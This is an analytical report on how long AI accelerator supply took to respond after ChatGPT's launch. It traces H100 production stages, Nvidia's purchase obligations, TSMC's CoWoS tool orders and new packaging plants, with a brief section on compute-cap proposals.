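# How long AI chip supply took to respond to the demand that ChatGPT set off

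## How an AI chip is made, and what counts as new capacity

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for training and running AI models. Several companies, chiefly Nvidia, design these chips, but nearly all of the world's supply passes through the factories of one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, demand for accelerators grew faster than TSMC and its suppliers could raise output. By July 2023, Nvidia's leading chip, the H100, had sold out until early 2024, according to *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), published by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis.

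How long supply took to respond depends on what counts as a response. A manufacturer can ship more chips by running idle machines, selling from stock or switching a line over from another product. These are all forms of slack, meaning room to increase shipments that existed before demand rose. New capacity means additional production lines, with tools installed, making parts that customers accept. Using slack raises shipments well before new lines do, so a measurement that combines the two will understate how long it takes to add capacity.

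### From silicon wafer to server

Nvidia designs the H100 and hires other firms to make it. In its annual report for the year to January 2024, Nvidia (2024) named TSMC and Samsung as makers of its wafers, and Micron, SK hynix and Samsung as suppliers of memory. Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet were among the contractors that assembled and tested its final products. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, estimates that designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer. This report leaves out design time because the H100 already existed when ChatGPT appeared. The US government had already restricted its export that autumn.

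Production starts with front-end fabrication, the making of processor dies on a silicon wafer 300 mm across. A fabrication plant, or fab, lays down thin films of material on the wafer, shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask to mark out shapes, etches away the unwanted material, and repeats this over hundreds of steps. It builds the transistors first, then the metal wiring on top of them. TSMC does this work for the H100 at its Fab 18 in Tainan, using a process it calls 4N. Each H100 die measures 814 square millimeters, close to the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, so a wafer holds only dozens of them. Testing the wafer and sawing it into separate dies then takes one to four weeks.

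High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made separately, as a vertical stack of memory chips with electrical connections running through the silicon. In 2023 a typical stack had eight memory chips on top of a controller chip and held 16 gigabytes. The standard H100 has five working stacks, for a total of 80 gigabytes, and a piece of blank silicon in place of a sixth for structural support. Patel and colleagues found that in mid-2023 only SK hynix was shipping the required generation, HBM3, in volume.

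TSMC combines the dies and the memory in a process called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, or CoWoS. It places the processor and its memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a sheet of silicon about a tenth of a millimeter thick that carries the wiring between them. It then attaches the interposer to a package substrate, which connects to the circuit board. An ordinary board cannot replace the interposer because each memory stack has over a thousand data lines, which have to be very short. All the memory for a package must be on hand before packaging begins, and if the packaging fails, the die and the memory are scrapped too.

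The packaged chip goes through a final functional test and "burn-in" at extreme temperatures and voltages. Contract manufacturers mount it on a circuit board to make the accelerator, then fit accelerators into servers for data centers. The industry calls fabrication the front end of the chain, and assembly, test and packaging the back end. The back end used to be the easy part, but the problems with AI chip supply in 2023 arose there.

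### Cycle time and capacity lag

People often confuse cycle time with capacity lag. Cycle time is how long one chip takes to move through an existing production line. Capacity lag is the time from a jump in demand until new lines deliver output.

For chips in general, ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, gives an average manufacturing cycle of 12 weeks, rising to more than six months for complex parts. Final assembly and test can add another 4 to 8 weeks. For AI accelerators in particular, Epoch AI works backward from the date of sale in the methodology of its AI Chip Components dataset:

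| Input | Where the count begins | Weeks before sale | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | The wafer leaves the fab complete | 10 | 8–14 |
| CoWoS packaging | The chip enters the packaging line | 8 | 6–10 |
| High-bandwidth memory | The memory joins a package, at the same step | 8 | 8–16 |

These intervals are working assumptions from general industry sources. Nobody outside the companies has measured how long H100s take to move through production, and Epoch AI cautions that real intervals vary by chip, designer and quarter. The 10 weeks for dies are counted from the completed wafer, so they leave out its entire time in the fab. In a separate analysis of 2025 supply, Epoch AI puts die fabrication about 16 weeks before shipment, probably counting from a point when the wafer is still being processed. The two figures do not conflict, but they cannot be combined in one calculation.

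Adding ECIA's 12-week average for fabrication to Epoch AI's 10 weeks for the later steps suggests that an H100 takes roughly 22 weeks, or five months, to go from bare wafer to sale. The true figure may well be higher, because fabrication takes longer with more complex processes and 4N is an advanced one.

Because of these lags, Epoch AI assigns two-thirds of the packaging behind any quarter's sales to the quarter before. So if shipments jump between April and June, most of the packaging took place between January and March, on lines that must have been running by then.

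Adding capacity by building a new fab takes 18 to 24 months on average, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022). In a shortage, manufacturers therefore start by running their existing fabs at higher capacity utilization, which is the share of available capacity in use at a given time. Even this takes time. In *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*, written for the same association during the 2021 chip shortage, Yinug warned that raising utilization is not like "flipping a switch".

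A buyer who orders chips in a slack year and gets them five months later has observed a cycle time, which does not show how quickly the industry can expand. A capacity lag ends only when the first chips come off the new line, so it already includes a cycle time, and adding another would count that time twice.

Some cases are close to the line between slack and new capacity. In June 2023 TSMC opened a packaging plant in Zhunan, Taiwan, with more floor area than all its other packaging sites together. Patel and colleagues pointed out that this was cleanroom space, far from fully tooled, and such space adds no output until it has tools. The empty space is best counted as slack, since it let TSMC skip the construction stage later on. TSMC's underused tools for packaging smartphone chips are also best counted as slack. Some of them could take over individual CoWoS steps, which could raise output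 without new building, but only while there were still idle tools to use.

### Why the scarcest input sets output

Every H100 needs one good processor die, five memory stacks and one pass through packaging. A surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another. If D is the number of dies available in a month, M the number of memory stacks and P the number of packages the CoWoS lines can complete, and if one ignores defects, then

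output = the smallest of D, M ÷ 5 and P.

Some invented monthly figures show what follows from this:

| | Dies | Memory, in sets of five stacks | Packaging | Accelerators made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| After doubling dies | 200,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| After doubling packaging | 100,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 | 60,000 |

Doubling the supply of dies doesn't raise output, because the extra dies go unused. Doubling packaging capacity raises output by only half, because memory then limits it to 60,000.

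2023 looked much like the top two rows. Sales of PCs and smartphones were weak, and TSMC was using less than 70% of its capacity for the family of processes that includes the H100's. Nvidia could get all the wafers it wanted. It ordered many of them early, and TSMC kept them almost finished in a store called a die bank until the packaging lines could take them. Packaging and memory had less spare capacity. AI chips already accounted for most of the demand for CoWoS and HBM, so Nvidia could take over the share of only a few weaker customers. Patel and colleagues estimate that the spare capacity ran out in the first quarter of 2023.

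A similar imbalance held two years later. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. The methodology of its components dataset gives slightly lower figures, 87% for packaging and 10% for wafers. The high shares show that little packaging or HBM was left to divert to AI chips, though they don't prove a shortage on their own. A fab making phone processors can switch some of its output to AI chips if the price is high enough, but a packaging line that already works almost entirely for AI has little other output to switch.

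The scarcest input can also change. By Epoch AI's estimates, the same four designers took 98% of CoWoS supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. New lines then lowered their share to between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year. Their share of HBM rose to 97% by the last quarter of 2025, as newer Nvidia chips carried far more memory each. The quarterly figures are uncertain, because a small change in the assumed lags moves consumption from one quarter to the next, but the direction of both changes fits what suppliers were reporting.

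To measure how quickly supply responded to ChatGPT, we should therefore look mainly at how long it took to add packaging capacity and, almost as important, memory capacity. Nvidia was not short of wafers in 2023, so knowing when a new wafer fab was finished would do little to explain supply that year.

### What a compute cap limits

A compute cap is an agreed limit on AI computing power. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, describes a ban on developing AI systems above a set threshold of computing power. Later proposals place limits at three points.

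A cap on training limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that may be used to train one model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes this approach. A cap on chips held limits how much hardware an owner may keep, or may keep without inspection, and is most naturally measured in chips or operations per second. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) analyzes a plan of this kind, in which every cluster above a certain size has to move into a monitored data center. A cap on chips made limits what the factories may produce, and is the rarest of the three. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that six would track chip production but only two would cap it. One agreement can combine several of these limits, but a tight cap on production idles the factories, while a cap on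 training alone lets them keep running.

Anyone designing a cap has to consider how quickly chip supply could grow after the cap ends or a country withdraws. The faster it could grow, the less time other governments may have to react. Stockpiles complicate this because, as Barnett notes, states that expect a ban may hoard chips beforehand.

### The stages to date

The count starts from a demand signal, the event or order that tells suppliers to expand. Between that signal and the first extra accelerators come seven stages, each of which needs a date:

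1. Notice: a supplier concludes that the extra demand is real and will last. The time this takes is the recognition lag.
2. Order: the supplier commits money and places orders for production tools.
3. Deliver: the toolmakers build the machines and send them. The wait from order to delivery is the equipment lead time.
4. Install: engineers set up the machines in a cleanroom and connect them, which requires that a cleanroom exists.
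5. Qualify: the supplier and its customer test the new line's output until it is good enough to sell.
6. Produce: the first salable chips pass through the line, which takes one cycle time.
7. Ship: finished accelerators reach the buyers.

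## Choosing the start date: from ChatGPT's launch to Nvidia's orders

An analyst can measure the response time from any of three public events. The earliest is ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. On 22 February 2023, Nvidia first told investors that demand had jumped. On 24 May 2023, it quantified the jump, forecasting revenue of $11.0 billion for the quarter then under way, up from $7.19 billion in the previous one. A fourth possible starting point is the date when Nvidia first placed larger orders with its suppliers. Nvidia has not announced that date, but its accounts narrow it to a three-month period.

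The choice of start date can change the measured delay by almost half a year. For example, if a new packaging line delivered its first output at the end of May 2024, the delay would be 18 months from ChatGPT's launch, 15 months from Nvidia's February 2023 report and 12 months from its May 2023 forecast.

### The three public dates

ChatGPT's launch is the right start date for measuring how long chip supply takes to respond to a surprise from outside the industry. The date is exact, and no chip company controlled it. But nobody could have known that day how much hardware the product's success would require, so a count from the launch includes the weeks or months that companies spent working that out. A supplier with a firm order would not need that time, so counting from the launch overstates how long such a supplier would take to respond.

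The February date comes from Nvidia's first quarterly earnings call after the launch. Chief executive Jensen Huang told analysts that activity around the company's AI services had "gone through the roof" (Gordon, 2023, *Nvidia CEO says A.I. has hit an 'inflection point'*). He dated the surge to the previous 60 days and said the company's view of the coming year had changed drastically in the last 60 or 90 (Nvidia, 2023, *Earnings Call Transcript*). Sixty days before the call was 24 December. Ninety days before was 24 November, slightly before ChatGPT came out, so Huang was clearly speaking loosely. Still, Nvidia had probably noticed the surge several weeks before it told investors.

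Counting from 22 February suits a study of what outsiders, such as investors or governments, could have known. It is a misleading measure of Nvidia's own reaction, because the reporting calendar set the date. The call also gave outsiders little idea of the size of the change, since Nvidia forecast revenue of $6.5 billion for the next quarter, only 7% more than the $6.05 billion it had just reported.

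The size of the demand became clear on 24 May, when Nvidia's $11.0 billion forecast implied growth of 53% in a single quarter, most of it expected to come from data centers. This date suits anyone who needs a demand signal too large to dismiss as noise, but it is the worst of the three for measuring the delay because Nvidia had already reacted. In Nvidia's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2023) for that day, chief financial officer Colette Kress says the company had secured much more supply for the second half of the year. A count from May therefore leaves out the time Nvidia took to notice the demand and place its first orders. The forecast also depended on how many chips Nvidia would have to sell, and it could be that high only because H100 production was already under way.

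### Demand before ChatGPT

The main objection to starting at the launch is that demand for AI chips was already growing. Nvidia's data center revenue rose 41% to $15.0 billion in the year to 29 January 2023, according to its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2023 Results*. Ten months of that year came before ChatGPT. The H100 began shipping in the quarter that ended in October 2022, and one quarter later it was bringing in much more revenue than its predecessor, the A100. In February 2023, Huang credited several breakthroughs that had come together in the middle and at the end of 2022.

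Growing demand does not cause a shortage if supply keeps up, and in 2022 Nvidia had too much supply. It took $2.17 billion of charges that fiscal year, largely because it had overestimated demand for its older gaming and data center chips, especially in China. The charges included $1.13 billion for purchases it had committed to but no longer expected to need. Most of the charges came before ChatGPT's launch. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results* gives $1.34 billion for May to July 2022, and its *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results* gives $0.70 billion for August to October. Nvidia wrote in its *2023 Annual Report* that its supply chain that year "swung from severe shortage to excess".

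In the quarter when ChatGPT appeared, Nvidia's data center revenue fell 6% from the quarter before, mainly because of lower sales in China. Sales to the largest cloud companies grew, but by less than Nvidia had expected, because some of them had paused at the end of the year, while ChatGPT was spreading, to reconsider their building plans. Kress called this a matter of timing and said the underlying demand was strong.

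Nvidia had also created some of the earlier growth. Several cloud companies bought its chips to support agreements to rent computing capacity back to Nvidia, for its own cloud service and research. Nvidia's commitments under these agreements totaled $2.23 billion in January 2023, over four to six years. Nvidia did not disclose how much of the 41% came from these chip purchases.

Data center revenue was $4.28 billion in February to April 2023. At the old growth rate of 41% a year, or about 9% a quarter, it would have reached about $4.7 billion in the next quarter. Nvidia's May forecast implied about $8.1 billion, if its other businesses stayed flat at $2.9 billion. By this rough calculation, the old trend accounts for only about a tenth of the expected increase.

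The H100 could explain some of the rest, since a successful new product can raise revenue without any outside shock. But Nvidia knew its launch schedule and would have allowed for it in its February forecast. Revenue for February to April came in 11% above that forecast, and Kress attributed the much larger rise Nvidia expected next to generative AI and large language models.

ChatGPT's launch is a reasonable start date for the demand shock, though it was probably not the only cause. Earlier demand matters more for explaining why Nvidia had chips and inventory ready.

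### What the large buyers ordered

The demand that ChatGPT set off came to Nvidia as orders from cloud companies, internet companies and start-ups, and the dates of those orders would be the best evidence of when it reached the chip industry. Nvidia named many of these buyers in May 2023 but gave no order dates. Microsoft, Google and Oracle were offering H100s to selected cloud customers, and Amazon was about to. CoreWeave and Lambda, two smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, had made H100s generally available. Meta had put an H100 system into service for its own AI teams.

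Chips that were running in a customer's data center in late May had entered production around the time of ChatGPT's launch or earlier, because the H100 has a cycle time of roughly five months and takes some weeks to install. Nvidia must have ordered those wafers before it could have seen the new demand, so this list does not show the first wave of orders after ChatGPT. Nvidia may, however, have decided later which customers would get the chips.

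A better piece of evidence is how far ahead customers were ordering. In May Kress said that demand from cloud companies, consumer internet companies, other businesses and AI start-ups had let Nvidia foresee its data center sales a few quarters further ahead. In February she had predicted that growth would accelerate through the year, but had not mentioned orders that far ahead. The large advance orders therefore probably arrived between the two calls. Some customers must have bought sooner, since Nvidia beat its forecast for the quarter that ended on 30 April.

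### Finding a private order in public accounts

Nvidia does not announce each order it places with TSMC or a memory maker, but it publishes three figures every quarter that reflect those orders:

- *Purchase and supply obligations* are what Nvidia has committed to buy and has not yet received.
- *Prepayments* are money it has paid suppliers in advance under supply agreements.
- *Inventory* is what it has received and not yet sold.

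An order first adds to obligations. When the goods arrive, they move from obligations to inventory, and when Nvidia sells them they become part of its cost of revenue. Obligations can therefore stay flat while a company orders heavily, if deliveries are just as heavy. To estimate new orders, one has to add the deliveries back:

supply received ≈ cost of revenue + change in inventory

new orders ≈ change in obligations + supply received

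Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on First Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results* covers the quarter from 30 January to 30 April 2023, because the company's fiscal year ends in January. Obligations rose from $4.92 billion to $7.27 billion, an increase of $2.35 billion. Cost of revenue was $2.54 billion and inventory fell by $0.55 billion, so Nvidia received about $2.0 billion of supply. It therefore placed about $4.3 billion of new orders, more than twice what it received.

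The table applies the same method to later quarters, in billions of dollars. The first three columns of figures are Nvidia's own, and the last two are estimates.

| Quarter ending | Obligations | Prepayments | Inventory | Supply received | New orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2023 | 4.92 | 3.45 | 5.16 | – | – |
| 30 April 2023 | 7.27 | 3.40 | 4.61 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 30 July 2023 | 11.15 | 3.81 | 4.32 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
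| 29 October 2023 | 17.11 | 3.67 | 4.78 | 5.2 | 11.1 |
| 28 January 2024 | 16.1 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 28 April 2024 | 18.8 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| 28 July 2024 | 27.8 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 17.3 |
| 27 October 2024 | 28.9 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 11.0 |

The estimates are slightly too high because cost of revenue includes some salaries and other items that are not purchases. This raises the last two columns equally, so it does not affect the gap between them.

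Nvidia's orders first jumped visibly in the quarter that ended on 30 April 2023. This fits what Kress said on 24 May about supply the company had already secured. Orders were then about twice deliveries for two more quarters. Nvidia attributed the increase in the July quarter largely to the long-term supply needs of its data center products.

The other two columns of published figures are less useful for dating the reaction. Prepayments barely moved until the quarter that ended in January 2024, so using them alone would date the reaction about nine months too late. Inventory fell at first because Nvidia was selling from stock. In January 2023 it held enough to cover 212 days of sales at the then-current rate, and by July only 97. This stock let Nvidia sell more before any of the new orders arrived.

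### How far to trust the obligations figure

The April 2023 jump may be somewhat smaller than it looks. In January Nvidia described the figure as covering inventory purchases and long-term supply, and in April it added "capacity" to the description. If the new wording added commitments that the old figure left out, part of the $2.35 billion increase is an accounting change. The figure also covers gaming chips, and Nvidia was releasing a new generation of them at the time. Neither factor is likely to explain the whole jump, because the July quarter's increase was larger and Nvidia did link that one to data centers.

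Waiting times also affect obligations. A company that orders $1 billion of parts a month and waits six months for delivery has $6 billion outstanding. If the wait falls to five months, the total falls to $5 billion, although the company is buying as much as before. Something similar happened to Nvidia at the end of 2023. Its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results* attributes a fall in obligations to shorter lead times for certain components. Nvidia's revenue rose 22% that quarter.

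On the earnings call for that quarter, UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri asked Nvidia about this apparent fall in supply. By his count, the total of inventory, purchase commitments and prepayments was down slightly. In the published figures, that total rose from $25.6 billion to $26.4 billion, although it fell from $21.9 billion to $21.4 billion without prepayments. The total may also count some money twice, if purchase commitments include goods that Nvidia has already partly paid for, so it is safer to follow each figure separately.

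Longer waits could have had the opposite effect in early 2023, by making Nvidia order further ahead without planning to sell more. This would change estimates of how much extra supply was coming, but it hardly affects the start date, because Nvidia committed more money to its suppliers that quarter either way.

Obligations can also jump without a demand shock. They rose only modestly in early 2024, to $18.8 billion according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on First Quarter Fiscal 2025 Results*, and then by another $9 billion in the three months to July. Nvidia said that the July figure included new commitments for Blackwell, the generation of chips after the H100's. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2025 Results* mentions further commitments for capacity and components. Someone who saw only the obligations figures might mistake the summer 2024 increase for a response to another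 shock like ChatGPT's launch. The accounts can show when a company ordered more, but the reasons have to come from other sources. For 2023, that source is Kress, who said in May that the new demand had led Nvidia to buy the extra supply quickly.

### The recognition lag from each date

Nvidia's recognition lag ends with its first enlarged order, which it placed sometime between 30 January and 30 April 2023. The time TSMC then took to decide whether to build new lines is a separate lag.

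Quarterly accounts only narrow the order's date to between two and five months after ChatGPT's launch. The modest forecast of 22 February suggests that the order came after that day, or roughly three to five months after the launch. This is weak evidence, because Nvidia could have been negotiating for supply without telling investors. A reasonable central estimate is the midpoint of the full range, three and a half months, which corresponds to an order in mid-March.

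| Start date | Recognition lag at Nvidia |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's launch, 30 November 2022 | 2 to 5 months |
| Nvidia's first public report, 22 February 2023 | 0 to 2 months; the order may have come up to three weeks before the report |
| Nvidia's $11.0 billion forecast, 24 May 2023 | None; the order came 1 to 4 months before the forecast |
| Nvidia's first enlarged order, February to April 2023 | 0 months by definition |

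## From TSMC's decision to new packaging lines

The earliest request for new packaging lines with a known date came near the end of the quarter in which Nvidia first increased its orders. On the *Q1 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), held on 20 April, chief executive C. C. Wei told an analyst that a customer had phoned in the previous two days to ask for a big increase in packaging capacity, especially CoWoS. He said TSMC was "still evaluating" the request.

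Wei did not name the customer, but Nvidia is the obvious candidate because it was the largest user of CoWoS. The phone call came about a month after Nvidia's first enlarged order, which is estimated to date from mid-March. Both dates could be right, because Nvidia may have used up the spare capacity on existing lines before it asked for new ones.

On the same call, chief financial officer Wendell Huang forecast that packaging revenue would fall in 2023 because customers were ordering less. Packaging had brought in about 7% of TSMC's revenue in 2022. Wei said it was too early to estimate what ChatGPT would add. Nearly five months after ChatGPT's launch, TSMC saw the new demand as good news but had not worked out how much capacity to add to meet it.

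### The equipment orders of 2023

TSMC does not announce its tool purchases, so the dates come from the Taiwanese trade press, which gets them from toolmakers. The fullest account is *Advanced Packaging in High Demand, TSMC and OAST Increasing Equipment Orders* (2023), published on 12 October by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce and based on a report in MoneyDJ. According to this account, TSMC resumed ordering CoWoS tools in April, placed a second wave of orders in June, added scattered orders over the summer, and placed another large wave in early October.

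The April date is hard to reconcile with Wei's statement on the 20th that TSMC was "still evaluating". Either TSMC decided within the next ten days, or it had already ordered some tools for a smaller plan. The June date has better support. On 5 June the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES reported rush orders for tools to package Nvidia's chips (Chen and Chan, in *TSMC rushes to increase packaging capacity for Nvidia AI chips*). June, about seven weeks after the customer's phone call, is therefore the safer date for a decision to expand in line with AI demand, and April is the earliest date for any order.

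The orders kept growing after that. In mid-July toolmakers were getting orders with short delivery times (Chen and Shen, *Backend fab toolmakers see short lead-time orders from TSMC*). Two weeks later Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) reported in *AI Expansion* that there were rush orders to fill TSMC's new plant in Zhunan. In late September TechNode, citing Taiwan's Economic Daily News, reported that TSMC had raised its tool orders by up to 30%. An executive at one toolmaker told MoneyDJ that another wave of orders in October surprised the toolmakers, who had thought TSMC's CoWoS orders were finished.

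The number of machines is less certain than the dates. In June, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Accelerates Expansion of Advanced Packaging Facilities* put the total at almost 30 sets of tools, due by mid-2024. By October, one supplier, Scientech, had more than 30 orders for wet-etching machines alone, and two others, GMM and C Sun, reportedly had over 40 from TSMC's Longtan site. These counts can't be added together because nobody defined a "set". Still, they suggest a much larger expansion in October than in June.

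A packaging line needs many kinds of machine, including ones that etch holes into the interposer, fill them with copper, bake the joints, seal the gaps with resin and grind the wafer thin. Patel and colleagues counted 28 upstream suppliers for CoWoS and high-bandwidth memory together. A new line cannot run until it has every kind of machine, so the slowest delivery determines when it can start.

### The call of 20 July 2023

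By July TSMC had decided to expand. The *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023) is the best record of what its managers believed while they were placing these orders. Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked what TSMC was doing for the customers waiting for AI chips. Wei answered that TSMC had no problem making the processor dies, but that CoWoS packaging capacity was very tight. He said TSMC could hardly meet all of its customers' needs and was adding capacity "as quickly as possible".

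When asked how much capacity TSMC would add, Wei said that "roughly probably 2x of the capacity will be added". Taken literally, that meant adding twice the existing capacity, which would have tripled the total. After the call, TSMC corrected the transcript to say that CoWoS capacity would double in 2024 from 2023.

The rest of TSMC's business was shrinking. The company shipped the equivalent of 12.0 million 300 mm wafers in 2023, down 21% from 15.3 million in 2022, according to TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2024). On the July call, it forecast that its 2023 revenue would fall by around 10% in dollars, compared with the low-to-mid single-digit decline it had expected in April. Wei blamed a weaker world economy and a slow recovery in China. He told an analyst that he expected almost every application except AI to be weak in the second half of the year.

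TSMC was also trimming its capital spending, which Huang said would be toward the lower end of the $32 billion to $36 billion planned for the year. Processors for AI servers brought in only about 6% of revenue. TSMC forecast that this business would grow by close to 50% a year for five years and still make up only a low-teens percentage of the total.

Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked how TSMC could tell whether the AI demand was real when customers were booking capacity so aggressively. Chairman Mark Liu said that TSMC could not extrapolate the "short-term frenzy" to the long term, or predict whether the sudden demand would continue or flatten out in 2024. For its long-term forecast, the company used a model that calculated demand from an assumed share of AI processors among data center processors, though Liu said TSMC had yet to fit the model to real data. He also expected AI chips to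 displace ordinary server processors as long as cloud companies kept their capital budgets fixed.

### Why TSMC ordered in installments

Despite Liu's doubts, TSMC doubled CoWoS capacity because doubling was a fairly safe bet. If CoWoS demand grew by 50% a year, in line with the company's forecast for AI processors, it would double in under two years. The extra lines would then fill up even if the frenzy faded. Tripling or quadrupling capacity would have been a bet that the frenzy would last.

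The cut in capital spending probably did not hold packaging back. By October TSMC had settled on spending about $32 billion for the year, with roughly 10% going to packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined, according to TrendForce's *TSMC 2023 Third Quarter Earnings Call Excerpts* (2023). That is about $3.2 billion, less than the $4 billion spread in TSMC's original spending range. When Laura Chen of Citi asked in July about the risk of building too much packaging capacity, Wei said he was concerned about having too little.

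TSMC's caution shows more clearly in the timing of its orders. Because tools arrived within about half a year, TSMC could order some, watch demand for another quarter and then order more. Ordering in installments limited the risk from a slump, but each installment had its own wait for delivery and installation. If TSMC had known in June how much capacity it would want in October, it could have ordered the October tools four months earlier. Some of the measured delay therefore comes from uncertainty about how much to build, and a supplier with firm long-term orders could have avoided that part of the delay.

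TSMC's caution most likely set the pace of expansion until about September, and the toolmakers' capacity set it afterward. On TSMC's call of 19 October, Wei said that the company was working to more than double capacity but that its suppliers' capacity limited it. That was probably true by then. It is less likely to have been true in the summer, since a toolmaker that believed TSMC had stopped ordering was not turning orders away.

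### Delivery, installation and qualification

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Preps More Advanced Tools For AMD’s MI300, Booming Sales Expected* cites a brokerage estimate that CoWoS tools took less than six months to deliver in the summer of 2023. Known shipments are consistent with this. By 12 October, Grand Process Technology and other suppliers had shipped nearly 20 machines. If TSMC ordered those machines after it resumed buying in April, none took much more than six months. Suppliers expected to deliver the October wave in March and April 2024, a slightly longer wait of five to seven months, as one would expect once orders had piled up.

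A quoted lead time is for one machine, and a large order takes longer to deliver. In June 2023, toolmakers had orders for almost 30 sets and were aiming to deliver them by mid-2024, so the last sets would arrive up to a year after the order. TSMC could start some lines well before then, which is why capacity rose in steps.

TSMC still has to connect, adjust and test a machine after delivery, then show that the whole line makes packages customers will accept. Press reports from 2023 give only a rough idea of how long this took. TechNode put delivery of the enlarged September order in the first half of 2024 and mass production in the second half. TrendForce's *TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Sees Surge with Rush Orders from NVIDIA, AMD, Amazon* (2023), drawing on the same newspaper report, put the completion of both delivery and installation in the first half, which would leave mainly testing for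 the months after.

Two later projects narrow the range. At a factory it bought in 2024, TSMC planned to receive tools from April 2025, spend about a quarter on trial production and start regular output in the second half of that year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s Newly Acquired AP8 Facility in Southern Taiwan Rumored to Start Production* (2024). That plan implies at least three months between the first tools and the first output. As of 4 December 2025, TSMC had recently begun installing and testing equipment at a new plant in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Speeds Advanced Packaging* (2025). Qin and Yang's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* reported that the first packaging plant at the site was in mass production by July 2026, so installation and qualification there took at most eight or nine months.

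Installing and qualifying new tools probably took three to six months after delivery in 2023 and 2024. Most of the tools went into plants that already had staff and a proven process, where the short end of that range is more plausible than in a new building. The estimate is based on plans and press reports, and a single packaging line could easily fall outside it.

### Finding floor space

Tools need a cleanroom, and the time it took to get one varied far more than the tools' delivery times. TSMC filled buildings it already had, bought one from another company and built new ones.

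| Site | Building | Tools arrive | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhunan and other existing plants | Zhunan under construction from 2020, open June 2023 | From 2023; October orders due March–April 2024 | Second half of 2024 for the orders enlarged in September 2023 |
| Former Innolux factory, Tainan | Bought August 2024 | From April 2025 (plan) | Second half of 2025 (plan) |
| Chiayi, phase 2 | Started mid-2024 | Late 2025 | By July 2026 |
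| Chiayi, phase 1 | Ground work May 2024, halted in June | 2026 (plan) | 2027 (plan) |
| Tongluo | Announced July 2023, construction from late 2024 (plan) | – | Third quarter of 2027 (plan) |

TSMC started the Zhunan plant in 2020, long before ChatGPT, and opened it on 8 June 2023, as the second wave of tool orders was going out. According to TSMC (2023), the plant was at first ready for a process that stacks chips vertically, but the company could shift capacity between processes, including CoWoS. TSMC estimated the plant's eventual capacity at more than a million wafers a year, or over 80,000 a month. That figure covers several kinds of packaging, so it is not comparable with CoWoS capacity.

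Besides using Zhunan, TSMC moved some packaging of smartphone chips from Longtan to southern Taiwan, which freed room at Longtan for CoWoS. It also outsourced some of the last step, attaching packages to substrates, to firms such as SPIL. The Economic Daily News reported that TSMC was also expanding sites in Hsinchu, central Taiwan and southern Taiwan.

Five days after the July call, TSMC confirmed that it would spend NT$90 billion, about $2.9 billion, on a new packaging plant in Tongluo, in northern Taiwan. The local science park authority had approved its application to lease the land, but TSMC gave no opening date, according to the Taipei Times (2023). TechNode's *TSMC to invest $2.88 billion in new AI chip plant* (2023) reported that the plant would be completed by the end of 2026 and begin mass production in 2027. TSMC was unwilling to predict demand for 2024, but it was confident about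 the long-term forecast. A plant that takes more than three years to build depends on that forecast, and hardly at all on whether the frenzy of 2023 lasted.

The Tongluo plant did not relieve the shortage that prompted it. In March 2024, Asia Business Daily's *TSMC to Establish Two Advanced Packaging Plants in Southwestern Taiwan* reported that construction would start at the end of that year, almost a year and a half after the announcement, with mass production in the third quarter of 2027. It is unclear whether TSMC has kept to that schedule. Even if it has, mass production will not start until four years after the plant was announced.

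The Chiayi plants, which TSMC started later, have overtaken it. Drilling began there in May 2024, but TSMC stopped work in June after workers found what looked like ancient ruins (TweakTown's *TSMC's work on CoWoS advanced packaging halted in Taiwan*). TrendForce (2024) reported that the original schedule had the first plant complete at the end of 2026 and in mass production by 2028. TSMC switched to the second plot, where it was installing tools about 17 months later and went into production roughly two years after starting. In 2024 Jun He, the TSMC vice president in charge of advanced packaging, had said that the company would build plants within two years instead of its usual three to five. TSMC roughly met that target at Chiayi, but only on the second plot.

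Buying a finished factory was faster than building one. On 15 August 2024 TSMC announced that it would pay NT$17.14 billion for a plant in Tainan where the display maker Innolux had closed its production line at the end of 2023 (TrendForce (2024)). The plant has a floor area of about 317,000 square meters, according to Focus Taiwan. Analysts expected TSMC to use it for CoWoS. The building needed only internal changes, and supply-chain sources told the China Times that TSMC had bought it mainly to avoid a lengthy environmental review.

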